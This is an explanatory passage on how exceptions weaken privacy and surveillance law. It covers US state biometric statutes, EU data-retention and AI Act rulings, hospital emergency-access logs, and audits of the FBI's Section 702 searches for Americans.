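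An AI developer could therefore gather two million faces in Texas to train a model that estimates age, without telling anyone. China's face-recognition rules similarly leave out algorithm training, though its general privacy statute probably still applies to that training. In Texas, a developer of face recognition for shop security would also be exempt, because the security exclusion covers the "development or deployment" of such a system, but a developer would need consent for a model that recognises loyal customers.

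The hardware shop could use its camera against thieves without posting a sign or asking people's permission. Because the whole section "does not apply" to security systems, the shop would also have no duty under it to protect the templates, delete them on time or refrain from selling them. Texas's general privacy law also covers biometric data but has a similar security exemption, according to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025).

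The association, whose members sell this equipment, defends the change as a clarification. The old law never defined "commercial purpose", and some suppliers had stopped offering products in Texas because consent was unworkable for security. But the new exception covers "any other illegal activity", which includes parking offences. Legislators could have met the suppliers' concern by limiting the exception to serious crime and keeping the duties to protect and delete the data.

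Under another clause, a company that later uses training data for a commercial purpose outside the exclusions becomes subject to the law's "provisions for the possession and destruction" of biometric data, and to penalties. The Security Industry Association thinks this also restores the duties of notice and consent. Neither duty appears in the clause, so a developer could argue that it still doesn't need consent from the people whose biometric data it collected.

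Under Texas law, a picture's existence on the internet does not alone count as consent to capture a face from it, unless the person in the picture "made [it] publicly available". This protects someone whose cousin posted a wedding photo, but a developer could argue that a person who posts a selfie has agreed to a face scan.

### Washington and Colorado

The Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment disclosure and retention of biometric identifiers* (2017) concerns enrolment, which means converting a biometric identifier into a template and storing it in a database that matches it to a specific person. The law's consent rule is weak because notice alone can be enough for commercial enrolment. A shop pursuing thieves needs neither notice nor consent, because the law exempts enrolment "in furtherance of a security purpose".

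Washington's security exception grew before the bill became law. The legislature first considered a definition of "security purpose" limited to preventing shoplifting, fraud and other theft of goods and services. The version it enacted also covers "other purposes in furtherance of" protecting software, accounts or people. An online game company could rely on the broader definition to take a voiceprint from every player it suspects of cheating.

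An AI developer that stores faces without linking them to particular people would not be enrolling anyone, so the 2017 law would not cover it. The developer would still have to consider Washington's later My Health My Data Act, which names biometric data and allows private lawsuits, according to Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)*.

Colorado's law was first modeled on BIPA. The original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB24-1130* (2024), allowed civil actions, and its findings cited shops that had turned people away after software wrongly matched them to suspected shoplifters. The Security Industry Association's *What to Know About Colorado's New Biometric Data Requirements* (2024) recounts with approval how industry groups objected and negotiators replaced the bill's text with one closer to the state's existing privacy act. The final law requires notice and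 consent but gives individuals no right to sue, according to Inside Privacy's *Colorado Privacy Act Amended to Include Biometric Data Provisions* (2024).

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024) also keeps every exception in the state's older privacy act, including uses for "public safety needs". A shop could try to rely on that phrase to scan for shoplifters, the practice that prompted the findings in the original bill. Since July 2025, however, the law has gone further than the older act by covering employees' data and more organisations, according to Byte Back's *Colorado Legislature Passes Biometric Privacy Bill* (2024).

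| State | Shop scanning for known thieves | Developer training a model on faces | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written release from everyone scanned | Written release | Anyone aggrieved |
| Texas | No notice or consent if it uses AI | No notice or consent, unless the system identifies individuals for a non-security purpose | Attorney general |
| Washington (2017 law) | No notice or consent | Rules apply only to templates matched to specific people | Attorney general |
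| Colorado | Consent, unless the public safety exception applies | Consent, unless another exception applies | State authorities only |

### Federal officers and the Privacy Act

These laws barely apply to the federal government. BIPA binds private entities, and Washington's definition of a "person" excludes any "government agency". In 2025 Texas restricted biometric identification by state and local public bodies, but only if gathering the data would infringe a right that people already have. Its definition of biometric data for that purpose also excludes anything generated from a photograph or video, which leaves out most face recognition. States also have little constitutional power to regulate how federal agencies do their work.

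In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers had an app, Mobile Fortify, that could identify people when a phone camera was pointed at their faces. It later published an internal government document under which people could not decline the scan and the agency could keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. The Department of Homeland Security has said the app is lawful under existing legal authority. Immigration law lets officers question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country, but the power to ask questions is a weak basis for searching a face database.

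The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal consent rule for government records. It bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, with twelve exceptions. One is for a "routine use", which the act defines as a use "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency must publish each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comment.

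"Routine" therefore has little to do with how often a disclosure happens. Suppose an agency collects addresses to post benefit cheques. If it publishes a notice adding disclosure to fraud investigators, it can send them the addresses without asking anyone. Sending the same addresses to immigration officers would be harder to call compatible, but the agency makes that judgement first, and people learn of it only if they read the notice. The agency decides for itself what the exception covers, and compatibility is the only limit on what it can include.

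The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. A student on a visa or a person seeking asylum has no claim under it, however broadly an agency interprets the exception for routine uses.

Another of the twelve exceptions lets an agency show a record to its own employees who "have a need for the record" in their work. It was at issue in *Social Security Administration v. AFSCME*. A federal judge had found that staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, probably lacked such a need for the personal records of millions of people, and had restricted their access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the restriction while the case continued, without explaining how it read the exception. The order was provisional, but it allowed DOGE staff access before the courts had finally decided whether the exception applied.

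### Counting the people a law leaves out

Most of the disputes in Illinois were about coverage. Judges asked whether an online shopper was a patient and whether a time clock was part of health care, and they never had to decide whether a company's interest outweighed a person's privacy. The Texas and Washington legislatures made similar choices when they treated security separately. Questions of coverage are usually easier to settle than a balancing test, and the answers are more predictable. The drawback is that a company whose conduct falls outside the law owes people nothing under it, whereas a European company that passes the balancing test still has to inform people and hear their objections.

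Excluding scans from a law's coverage also makes the loss hard to measure, because the exception share counts only covered scans. If a Texas shop scans 5,000 faces a day to catch thieves, the law covers none of those scans, so the exception share is 0 ÷ 0. An auditor could find out how many people the exclusion affects only by asking the shop for its own count, which the biometric law doesn't require it to keep.

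## European courts and security exceptions

Several EU governments ordered telecom companies to keep everyone's phone and internet records for the police, and argued that an EU privacy law did not cover these orders. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2016 and has since ruled repeatedly on how far a security exception can extend.

### The confidentiality rule and Article 15

The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone reads a user's device. Article 5(1) similarly bars everyone except the users from storing records of a call, message or connection without the users' consent. These records don't include what people said, but they do include traffic data, which shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data, which shows which mast a phone was using. A telecom company may keep the records it needs to carry the call and send the bill, but must delete or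 anonymize them afterwards.

Under the exception in Article 15(1), member states may restrict confidentiality by law to protect national security, defence or public security, or to fight crime or misuse of the network, if the restriction is necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The article gives data retention for a limited period as an example. In 2006 the EU went further with a directive that required telecom companies in every member state to keep everyone's records. The Court struck down that directive in April 2014, but many of the national laws based on it stayed in force.

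Tele2 Sverige, a Swedish phone company, stopped keeping customers' communications records and sued when Sweden's telecoms regulator ordered it to start again. The Czech government argued that the ePrivacy Directive did not apply to data-retention laws, because their only aim was to fight crime and the directive excludes the state's own criminal-law activities. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument because Article 15 of the directive sets the conditions for such laws and would otherwise have no purpose. Governments therefore could not use the exception in Article 15 to place these laws outside the directive.

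The Court also held that the exception must not "become the rule", because that would leave the ban on storage "largely meaningless". Sweden's law covered people without even an indirect link to crime, and people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. By this reference's measure, the exception share was close to 100%, since companies stored practically every record whether or not the user agreed. The Court still allowed targeted retention, limited to people or places with an objective link to serious crime. A court or independent body would have to approve police access to the records in advance, except in urgent cases.

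### The limits set in 2020

Courts in France and Belgium then asked the Court of Justice whether terrorism could justify general data retention. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), the Court kept the ban on such retention for fighting crime but permitted it, within limits, for protecting national security.

The Court ranked the aims, with national security first, then fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security, then fighting crime in general. The more a measure reveals about people's lives, the higher its aim has to rank.

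| What companies must keep | National security | Serious crime | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, during a genuine threat | No | No |
| Traffic and location data for targeted people or areas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone's IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users' names and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

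A government that wants to keep everyone's traffic data needs solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The general risk of unrest or crime is not enough. Each retention order must have an end date. The government may renew the order if the threat continues, but retention must not become systematic. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists.

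Finally, the authorities may use the records only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. If a state stores everyone's location data because of a terrorist threat, detectives can't search it to find a burglar. This limit addresses the problem that Volokh illustrated with street cameras, where the authorities find new uses for a system that is already paid for.

The judges normally require a link between the danger and the people whose data a company keeps, but for the national security clause they accepted the threat itself as a sufficient link to everybody. This is an obvious weak point, because much then depends on who decides that there is a threat.

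### France and Denmark keep the records

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the ruling in April 2021. It accepted terrorism as a threat to national security, and added espionage, foreign interference and the growing activity of radical and extremist groups. It told the government to reassess the threat regularly, and the government then ordered general retention one year at a time. The court also reasoned that investigators of serious crime could access the stored records through a "quick freeze", an order to preserve data a company already holds. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, argues that the Conseil d'État distorted the EU court's position. The criticism seems fair, at least of the quick freeze, which let police investigate crime with records that could be kept only for national security.

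Denmark tried to reach the same result by statute. Its drafters wanted retained data to be available to police "to the widest extent possible" under EU law, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024). The law, which took effect on 30 March 2022, let the justice minister order general retention for up to a year on national security grounds, and let police use the records against serious crime as well. In the explanatory notes, the drafters acknowledged a "substantial litigation risk". Lund, who chairs the Danish digital rights group IT-Pol, writes in *The new Danish data retention law* that this phrase had never appeared in a Danish law before.

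Six days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) rejected the argument Denmark had made in an Irish murder case. The court reasoned that if police could search security records for ordinary suspects, their powers would depend on whether their country faced a terrorist threat at the time, which has nothing to do with the crime. The ban on keeping everyone's records to fight crime would also lose its effect. The same day, Denmark's police and prosecution chiefs told their staff to stop asking for the data except in national security cases.

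The general retention continued. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata*, a one-year order from 30 March 2026, covers calls, texts and phone locations and follows a similar order for the previous year. The attached threat assessment puts the terrorist threat at four out of five, describes Russian sabotage and Iranian plots, and cites two Swedes sentenced in February 2026 over grenades thrown at the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen.

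Yet Lund found that Danish intelligence assessments had consistently called the terrorist threat "serious" since the mid-2000s. The number of people charged with terrorism offences fell from 42 in 2021 to 5 in 2025, although charges for other crimes against the state rose from 8 to 22. If the threat never drops below the level that justifies retention, the government can renew the order every year indefinitely. Courts review the order only if someone sues the ministry, and it may expire before they rule.

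### "Targeted" at two-thirds of the population

After losing access to the security records, Danish police turned to targeted retention, which the Court permits for serious crime. The law divides the country into three-kilometre squares. Companies must keep the records of mobile phones in any square where reported serious crimes, or residents convicted of them, reach 1.5 times the national average over three years. Serious crimes are those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus some lesser offences. The law also covers airports, stations, major roads, police buildings and other sensitive sites.

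The threshold is less selective than it sounds because, as Lund explains, it compares raw numbers of crimes without adjusting for how many people live in a square. Denmark has about 43,000 square kilometres of land, or nearly 4,800 squares, averaging about 1,200 residents each. If everyone were equally likely to be a victim of crime, any square with more than about 1,850 residents would pass the threshold. A town of 4,000 people inside one square would pass even if its crime rate per person were half the national rate.

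The official estimate is consistent with this calculation. In the Danish Ministry of Justice's *L 93* (2022), a reply to a parliamentary question, police calculated that the squares chosen for reported crime cover 9% of the land but contain the homes of 65% of the population. Adding the sensitive sites raises these shares to 11% and 67%. By 2024 police were about to add areas with many convicted residents, home to roughly another 7% of the population, according to the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 590* (2024). These figures count only where people live, so they leave out someone who lives in a village outside the zones but works in Copenhagen and leaves a record there every day.

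The law also allows narrower targeting of people convicted of serious crimes and phones that police have tapped. The ministry suspended that part because police expected to need years to build the computer systems for it. In 2024 it was on hold, while Denmark was applying the method that covers most of the population.

Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the first data retention law in 2015 and the second in 2021. The third, of July 2022, sets crime thresholds for retention by district. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, criticised the proposed thresholds of three, five and seven serious offences per 1,000 inhabitants because he calculated a national average of 11 over three years. If the thresholds count offences per year, the comparable average is about 3.7, so an average district would still meet the lowest threshold but not the other two. In practice, the retention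 zones cover almost the whole country.

The Court of Justice had given the drafters some help in the Irish case by accepting an area's average crime rate as a criterion, even without any sign that someone was planning a particular crime there. But it also warned that states could not use such criteria to bring back general retention. Lund thinks that "high" crime, the Court's usual wording, can't mean merely above average, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights warned that area-based retention could cover practically everyone. They have the better argument, since a measure that reaches two-thirds of the population can hardly be an exception.

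In September 2024 the Belgian court rejected some of the challenges to the 2022 law and referred the remaining questions to the Court of Justice. Industry group EuroISPA's *Data retention rules in Belgium* (2024) reports that the court approved retention by geographical zone. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the EU judges, proposed that they find several of the law's rules contrary to EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). MLex's *Belgian data law must have strict conditions to protect privacy* (2026) reports that, in his view, strict safeguards could save the law.

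### Why police want everyone's records

Police cannot target a person they do not yet suspect. In the Irish case, a woman disappeared in August 2012 and her remains were found in September 2013. Phone records, which Irish law then required companies to keep for two years, helped convict a man of her murder. A quick freeze ordered after the discovery could have saved only the records that companies still held. Danish mobile operators, for instance, keep one kind of location data for about two weeks. Ireland and France told the EU judges that targeted retention and quick freezes could not replace general retention.

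The judges answered that prosecutions rest on many kinds of evidence, and that police may freeze records at the first stage of an investigation, including those of a missing person and their contacts. Freezing records helps if police suspect a crime early, but does little if nobody discovers a murder for a year, which is the strongest argument for general retention. The police also have a strong case for retention when offences are committed online, because an IP address may be the only lead. The Court accepted this in 2020 when it allowed states to keep everyone's IP addresses.

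There is little evidence for a broader need. Lund writes that Danish governments have offered only anecdotes since 2007, usually without separating the records companies kept because of the law from those they kept for billing. Until 2014, Denmark also made companies log the source and destination of every 500th internet packet. It dropped the requirement because police had been unable to use the data. Governments could strengthen their case by publishing how often police solved a crime with records that companies would otherwise have deleted.

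### The 2024 ruling and a new EU law

Under a French scheme against illegal file-sharing, copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who share films or music. A public authority, originally called Hadopi, then asks internet providers to identify these people and sends them warnings. Copyright infringement of this kind is not serious crime, and in 2020 the Court had allowed general retention of IP addresses only to fight serious crime and protect security.

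In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (April 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the scheme on several conditions. Providers must store names, IP addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use an address only to identify its holder. If the same person is caught repeatedly, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link the person's name to the titles of the works, since a list of films can reveal a lot about someone. That review can't be fully automated, and an independent body must check the whole system at regular intervals.

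The journal eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the ruling as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* accuses the judges of revising their position to rescue the French scheme. The Court kept its ranking of aims but now regards keeping IP addresses as less intrusive when they are stored separately, so a less important aim can justify it. Denmark had wanted the Court to move this way. Its 2022 law treated IP addresses as mere subscriber details, and Lund reported that the government planned to argue for that reading in this case.

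The technical conditions are worth having because an auditor can more easily check whether a database keeps data separate than judge whether a threat is serious. But the protection they offer depends on thousands of providers building their systems properly, and the states that want the data have little reason to verify that they do.

The European Commission has been preparing a new EU-wide retention law, which EDRi expected it to propose in 2026. Legislators could rewrite Article 15, but the Court bases its limits on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above any directive. The Court used the Charter to annul the 2006 directive. A new law could fairly safely follow the 2024 ruling on IP addresses, but a duty to keep everyone's call and location records for ordinary policing would face the same objections as before.

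### Live face recognition in the AI Act

For police use of live face recognition, EU legislators wrote similar limits into a statute before the technology became routine. Article 5 of the AI Act, in application since February 2025, bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
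- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The list has no catch-all clause. The article does not authorise any scanning by itself, so a country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, which may be stricter. Police may search only for specifically targeted people, and must limit the time, the area and the people covered.

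Police also need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Before using a system, police must assess its impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. Law enforcement entries are in a section closed to the public. National authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes totals.

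Those reports count decisions on authorisation requests. One authorisation to look for a murder suspect at a stadium could mean scanning the faces of 60,000 spectators without their consent, but it would appear in the published figures as one use.

Police have a reasonable objection to the closed list. If a camera at a railway station is already scanning every traveller for a murderer, also searching for a wanted burglar might catch the burglar and would intrude almost no further on the other travellers. But each added name would make it easier to justify keeping the camera on after the murderer's arrest. Legislators accepted that some burglars would not be caught in order to keep live scanning rare, which is defensible if it does stay rare.

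The AI Act has a larger gap because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the retention cases, the Court could examine what governments did in the name of national security because the ePrivacy Directive covered the telecom companies they gave orders to. A face-recognition system run by an intelligence service, however, may fall outside the AI Act altogether, and a government that reads "national security" as broadly as the Conseil d'État did could exclude many other systems.

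### Hungary and the Pride march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law banning assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. The law passed within a day of its introduction, and the ban was aimed at Pride marches. Taking part became a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The law also allowed police to use face recognition for all minor offences, when previously they could use it only for more serious ones.

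Article 5 would plainly prohibit live scanning of the marchers. Joining a banned march is not among the 16 kinds of offence, does not carry a four-year prison sentence, and threatens nobody's life. The advantage of a closed list is that a judge would not have to weigh the government's interest against the marchers' rights.

Hungary's system, however, did not have to work live. Police could send a still image from a camera to a forensic institute, which compared it with the state's collection of identity photographs. Civil liberties groups argued that police could do this fast enough during a march for it to count as real-time. The Commission's guidelines partly support this argument, since they treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. A search made during the march would therefore fall under the ban, but one made the next morning probably would not.

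The AI Act sets weaker rules for later searches. These must be linked to a criminal offence, however minor, and police need no authorisation when first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. A government that made attending a protest an offence could claim that the required link exists, but it would still have to meet the strict-necessity test in the EU's police data directive and respect the Charter's protection of peaceful assembly.

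Police banned the Budapest march of 28 June 2025. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, and well over 100,000 people came by the organisers' estimate. Prosecutors charged him in January 2026. In a separate case, an advocate general advised the Court of Justice in June 2025 that the restrictions underlying the ban breached EU law. Police announced in July 2025 that they would not pursue fines against the participants, so no court had to rule on whether identifying them from photographs would have been lawful.

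### Which limits held

Judges enforced the limits best when they could decide by comparing two documents. For example, if a retention order was issued for national security and police request the data to investigate a robbery, the request fails. It was similarly easy to judge whether approval was independent. In the Irish case, the Court found that a senior police officer could not approve requests from other police, even with help from a semi-independent unit, and that later review by a judge did not make up for the lack of independent approval.

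States wrote laws that got around the limits that depended on facts they supplied themselves. The government that wants the records assesses the threat, decides each year whether it continues, and sets the crime threshold that makes an area "targeted". The Court never approved a permanent threat or targeted areas covering 67% of residents, but it left states enough room to try both until it heard another case.

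Governments also benefit from delaying compliance. Denmark acknowledged in 2017 that its retention law breached EU law, but it postponed the revision five times and kept the old law in force until 2022. Police used retained data in more than 10,000 criminal cases from 2007 on, and the ministry planned no automatic review of them. When Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the country's 2022 law to the Court of Justice in *Case C-661/24, Académie Fiscale and Others* (2025), it also asked whether it could keep an unlawful law in effect temporarily so that the authorities could keep using the data already collected. The Court of Justice had refused to let national courts do that in 2020. An order to delete the records would remove much of the benefit of delay. The AI Act already requires deletion when a judge refuses to authorise a live scan.

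## Audits and logs of exceptions in use

Statutes and court rulings define when an exception applies, but finding out how people use it requires a log of each use and an audit that checks the entries against the rule. Hospitals, the FBI and British police have all kept such records, though some uses were never logged.

### Emergency access to patient records

Hospital computer systems usually grant access by role, so a nurse on a heart ward can open the records of that ward's patients. But clinicians sometimes need records their role doesn't cover, such as when a visitor collapses in the car park or a surgeon asks a colleague from another department to look at a scan. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Rostad, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass the controls, because in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy. Designers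 often call this feature "break the glass", after fire alarms. The clinician gives a reason, the record opens, and the system logs the event.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. They found that the exceptions were used in ways "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was huge, and many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative, so nobody could realistically audit it for misuse.

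Suppose staff at a large hospital break the glass 100,000 times a month, and a reviewer needs five minutes to compare each entry with the patient's treatment. Checking the full log would take more than 8,300 hours, or about a month's work for 55 people. Checking even 3% of the entries would take one reviewer well over a month.

Rostad and Edsberg treated the minority of informative reasons in the log as evidence of where the ordinary permissions were too narrow. If physiotherapists break the glass every Monday to read about newly referred patients, the hospital can give them access whenever it receives a referral. The log then contains fewer exceptions and is easier to review, but little changes for the patients, because the same physiotherapists read the same records. A drop in an exception's use may therefore simply mean that the ordinary rule now permits the same access.

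### Phone records on a post-it note

US law generally requires the FBI to serve a subpoena or a similar legal demand before a phone company hands over a customer's call records. The company may disclose them voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. From 2003, FBI staff sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", claiming urgency and often promising that legal papers would follow. In many cases there was no emergency.

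The Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, came across the FBI's exigent letters while reviewing another kind of FBI demand. According to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2010), findings in two earlier reports prompted the full investigation. The Inspector General's office published its conclusions in *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010).

Phone company employees working inside FBI offices also gave out records in response to emails, phone calls, conversations and post-it notes, without legal process or even an exigent letter. FBI policy required staff to document their authority for a formal demand, but an oral request could avoid that paperwork. The number of exigent letters is therefore only a minimum count of the requests made without legal process. EPIC's *Inspector General Finds "Egregious Breakdown" in FBI Oversight* (2010), a summary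 by a privacy group, adds that the FBI improperly obtained reporters' call records.

The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007, after the Inspector General's first report. It had earlier tried to fix the problem by issuing legal demands for records it already held, and the Inspector General called its first corrective efforts seriously deficient. Demands issued afterwards could make the files look complete, but they couldn't show that an emergency had existed when the agent asked for the records. An auditor who checked only for a matching document might have approved requests that the exception was never meant to cover.

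### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

The FBI's searches under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act have a much longer statistical record. The section, enacted in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the statute's term for these Americans is "unconsenting". FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

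Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting it will, and be narrow enough to return little else. Justice Department lawyers audit the searches and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the FBI's procedures every year.

Audits found few problems until about 2016, when violations began to rise. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the constitution. The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring staff to record a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, but staff could pick the reason from a menu.

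The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists later violations, including searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI searched for the donors with a batch tool, which applies one justification to a whole list of names.

In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu met the requirement for a written statement of facts. Hospital staff had also picked ready-made reasons. A menu shows users which answers the system will accept, so someone without a good reason can still pick an accepted answer.

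### Defaults, written reasons and lawyers

Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The designers wanted nobody to miss a warning of an attack, but an agent checking a name for an unrelated purpose could search the intercepted messages without knowing it. In June and August 2021, the FBI reversed the default so that users had to opt in.

Searches for Americans dropped sharply within months. The court compared two three-month periods and called the new default the "only apparent explanation". This is strong evidence that a simple change worked, but the FBI had also begun requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches in June 2021, which may explain some of the drop.

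In autumn 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a text box in which staff had to explain the facts behind each search for an American. Some staff then found ways to open the results without filling it in, so from September 2023 they had to enter the explanation before the system would run the search. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4% to 3.1%. In the year from April 2024 it was below 1%.

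In April 2024, Congress also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, unless there is a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval.

The yearly totals come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and, for 2022, from the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

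| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Reasons in the user's own words; senior approval for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Reason required before the search; a lawyer's approval for every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval for every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No major addition |

In the first year under the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the legal test itself. Typing errors caused 37 of the 68, and in another 13 the user forgot to restrict the search, for example to a particular type of case. In the remaining 18, or 0.2% of all searches, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. A typing error that brings up a stranger's messages is still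 an intrusion, but it calls for better software rather than a stricter rule.

FBI staff now hardly use the batch tool. They ran 51 approved batches in the spring of 2022 and at most ten in any quarter after mid-2023. Batches produced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021. Since a lawyer has had to approve every batch, reviewers have found two batch searches that failed the legal test. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) also credits prior approval with helping to reduce violations.

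The approvers work for the FBI, so their approval is a weaker check than the independent authorisation that European courts require for police access to phone records. The Deputy Director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. One former holder of the post recalled refusing several, and another witness put the number at "two or three". Nobody can check these figures because the FBI does not track refused requests. If approvers accept nearly every request, staff may have learned to ask only when they should, or the approvers may not be reviewing requests carefully. A record of refusals and the reasons for them would help an auditor tell which.

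An earlier requirement for approval had failed because FBI agents decided whether it applied. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for one, although auditors found several searches that required one. When the FBI reported no such searches for Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

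The 2024 law banned such searches, except those needed to respond to a threat of death or serious injury or to fulfil legal duties, such as giving defendants evidence that may help them. The FBI's software now stops a user who selects "evidence of a crime" as the purpose. If a lawyer approves an exception, technical staff run the search. Reviewers found no mislabelled searches of this type in 2025.

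The FBI's use of the legal-duty exception has grown quickly, from 17 searches in the year to November 2023 to 113 the next year and 1,081 in 2025. ODNI attributes such changes to the number and type of court cases. The searches may benefit defendants, and ODNI's explanation is plausible, but a single total can't confirm it. The number of cases behind the 1,081 searches would show whether prosecutors had more cases or were searching more in each one.

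### Searches that nobody counted

Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a filtering tool that the new controls did not cover. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, reports that the FBI did not count, track or audit the tool's searches for Americans, and that staff did not record reasons for them or obtain approval. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The 2024 total of 5,518 is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and the compliance rate covers only logged searches.

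The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool less alarmingly, as a drop-down menu for narrowing search results. An agent who had lawfully looked up a foreign suspect might, for instance, pick one American from a list of the suspect's contacts. Congress wanted agents to stop and give a reason before looking for a particular American, and the menu made that search quicker and removed the pause. There is a case for calling this sorting, since the agent was already entitled to read all the suspect's messages. But defining "search" that narrowly works like a scope exclusion, because it exempts the activity from both the rule and the logging.

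The Brennan Center, relying on newspaper reports of a classified court opinion from March 2026, says that the FBI went on using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA also have such tools. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans.

When FBI staff fail to mark a search as being about an American, the search skips the protections and is left out of the total. In 2021, reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, and over 90% of them had this error. In the year after the 2024 law, reviewers checked samples of searches labelled as foreign and found the same error in 66, or 0.6% of those they checked. One employee using outdated guidance had made 37 of the 66 searches.

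The totals also depend on the counting rules. For 2022, ODNI put the FBI's total at about 204,000 under the old method and 119,383 after removing repeated searches for the same term. The rule for batches raises the total, because if one of fifty names in a batch belongs to an American, all fifty count. The auditors' 9,089 and ODNI's 5,518 cover overlapping twelve-month periods, but only ODNI's figure excludes repeats. Comparing a 2021 figure from one source with a 2024 figure from another could greatly overstate or understate the fall.

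The amount of data available to search also varies, which distorts comparisons between years, but a reader can correct for this. Section 702 had 291,824 targets in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, but the FBI received data on only 3.67% of them in 2024 and 3.02% in 2025, or about 10,700 and 10,600 targets. The FBI's searches for Americans rose by a third in 2025 while its pool of targets stayed about the same size. The rise is small compared with the earlier fall, and confusion over new rules and the uncounted filter searches probably lowered the 2024 figure.

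### Who reviews the log, and for how long

Controls reduced the number of labelled searches so much that Justice Department lawyers could check every one in 2024. In 2023, they could examine only a fraction, and the court warned that serious violations might have gone undetected.

The FBI's own audit office was much too weak for its task. The unit that audited these searches had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts empty. In 2025 the FBI moved to place the office under another division and abolished its director's post. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026.

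Section 702 expired in June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it, but existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. The expiry date has given critics a regular chance to bargain, and the 2024 controls came out of the previous renewal. It has been less effective at ending the exception, because an order signed before the expiry date can remain in force for months afterwards.

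### British police and live face recognition

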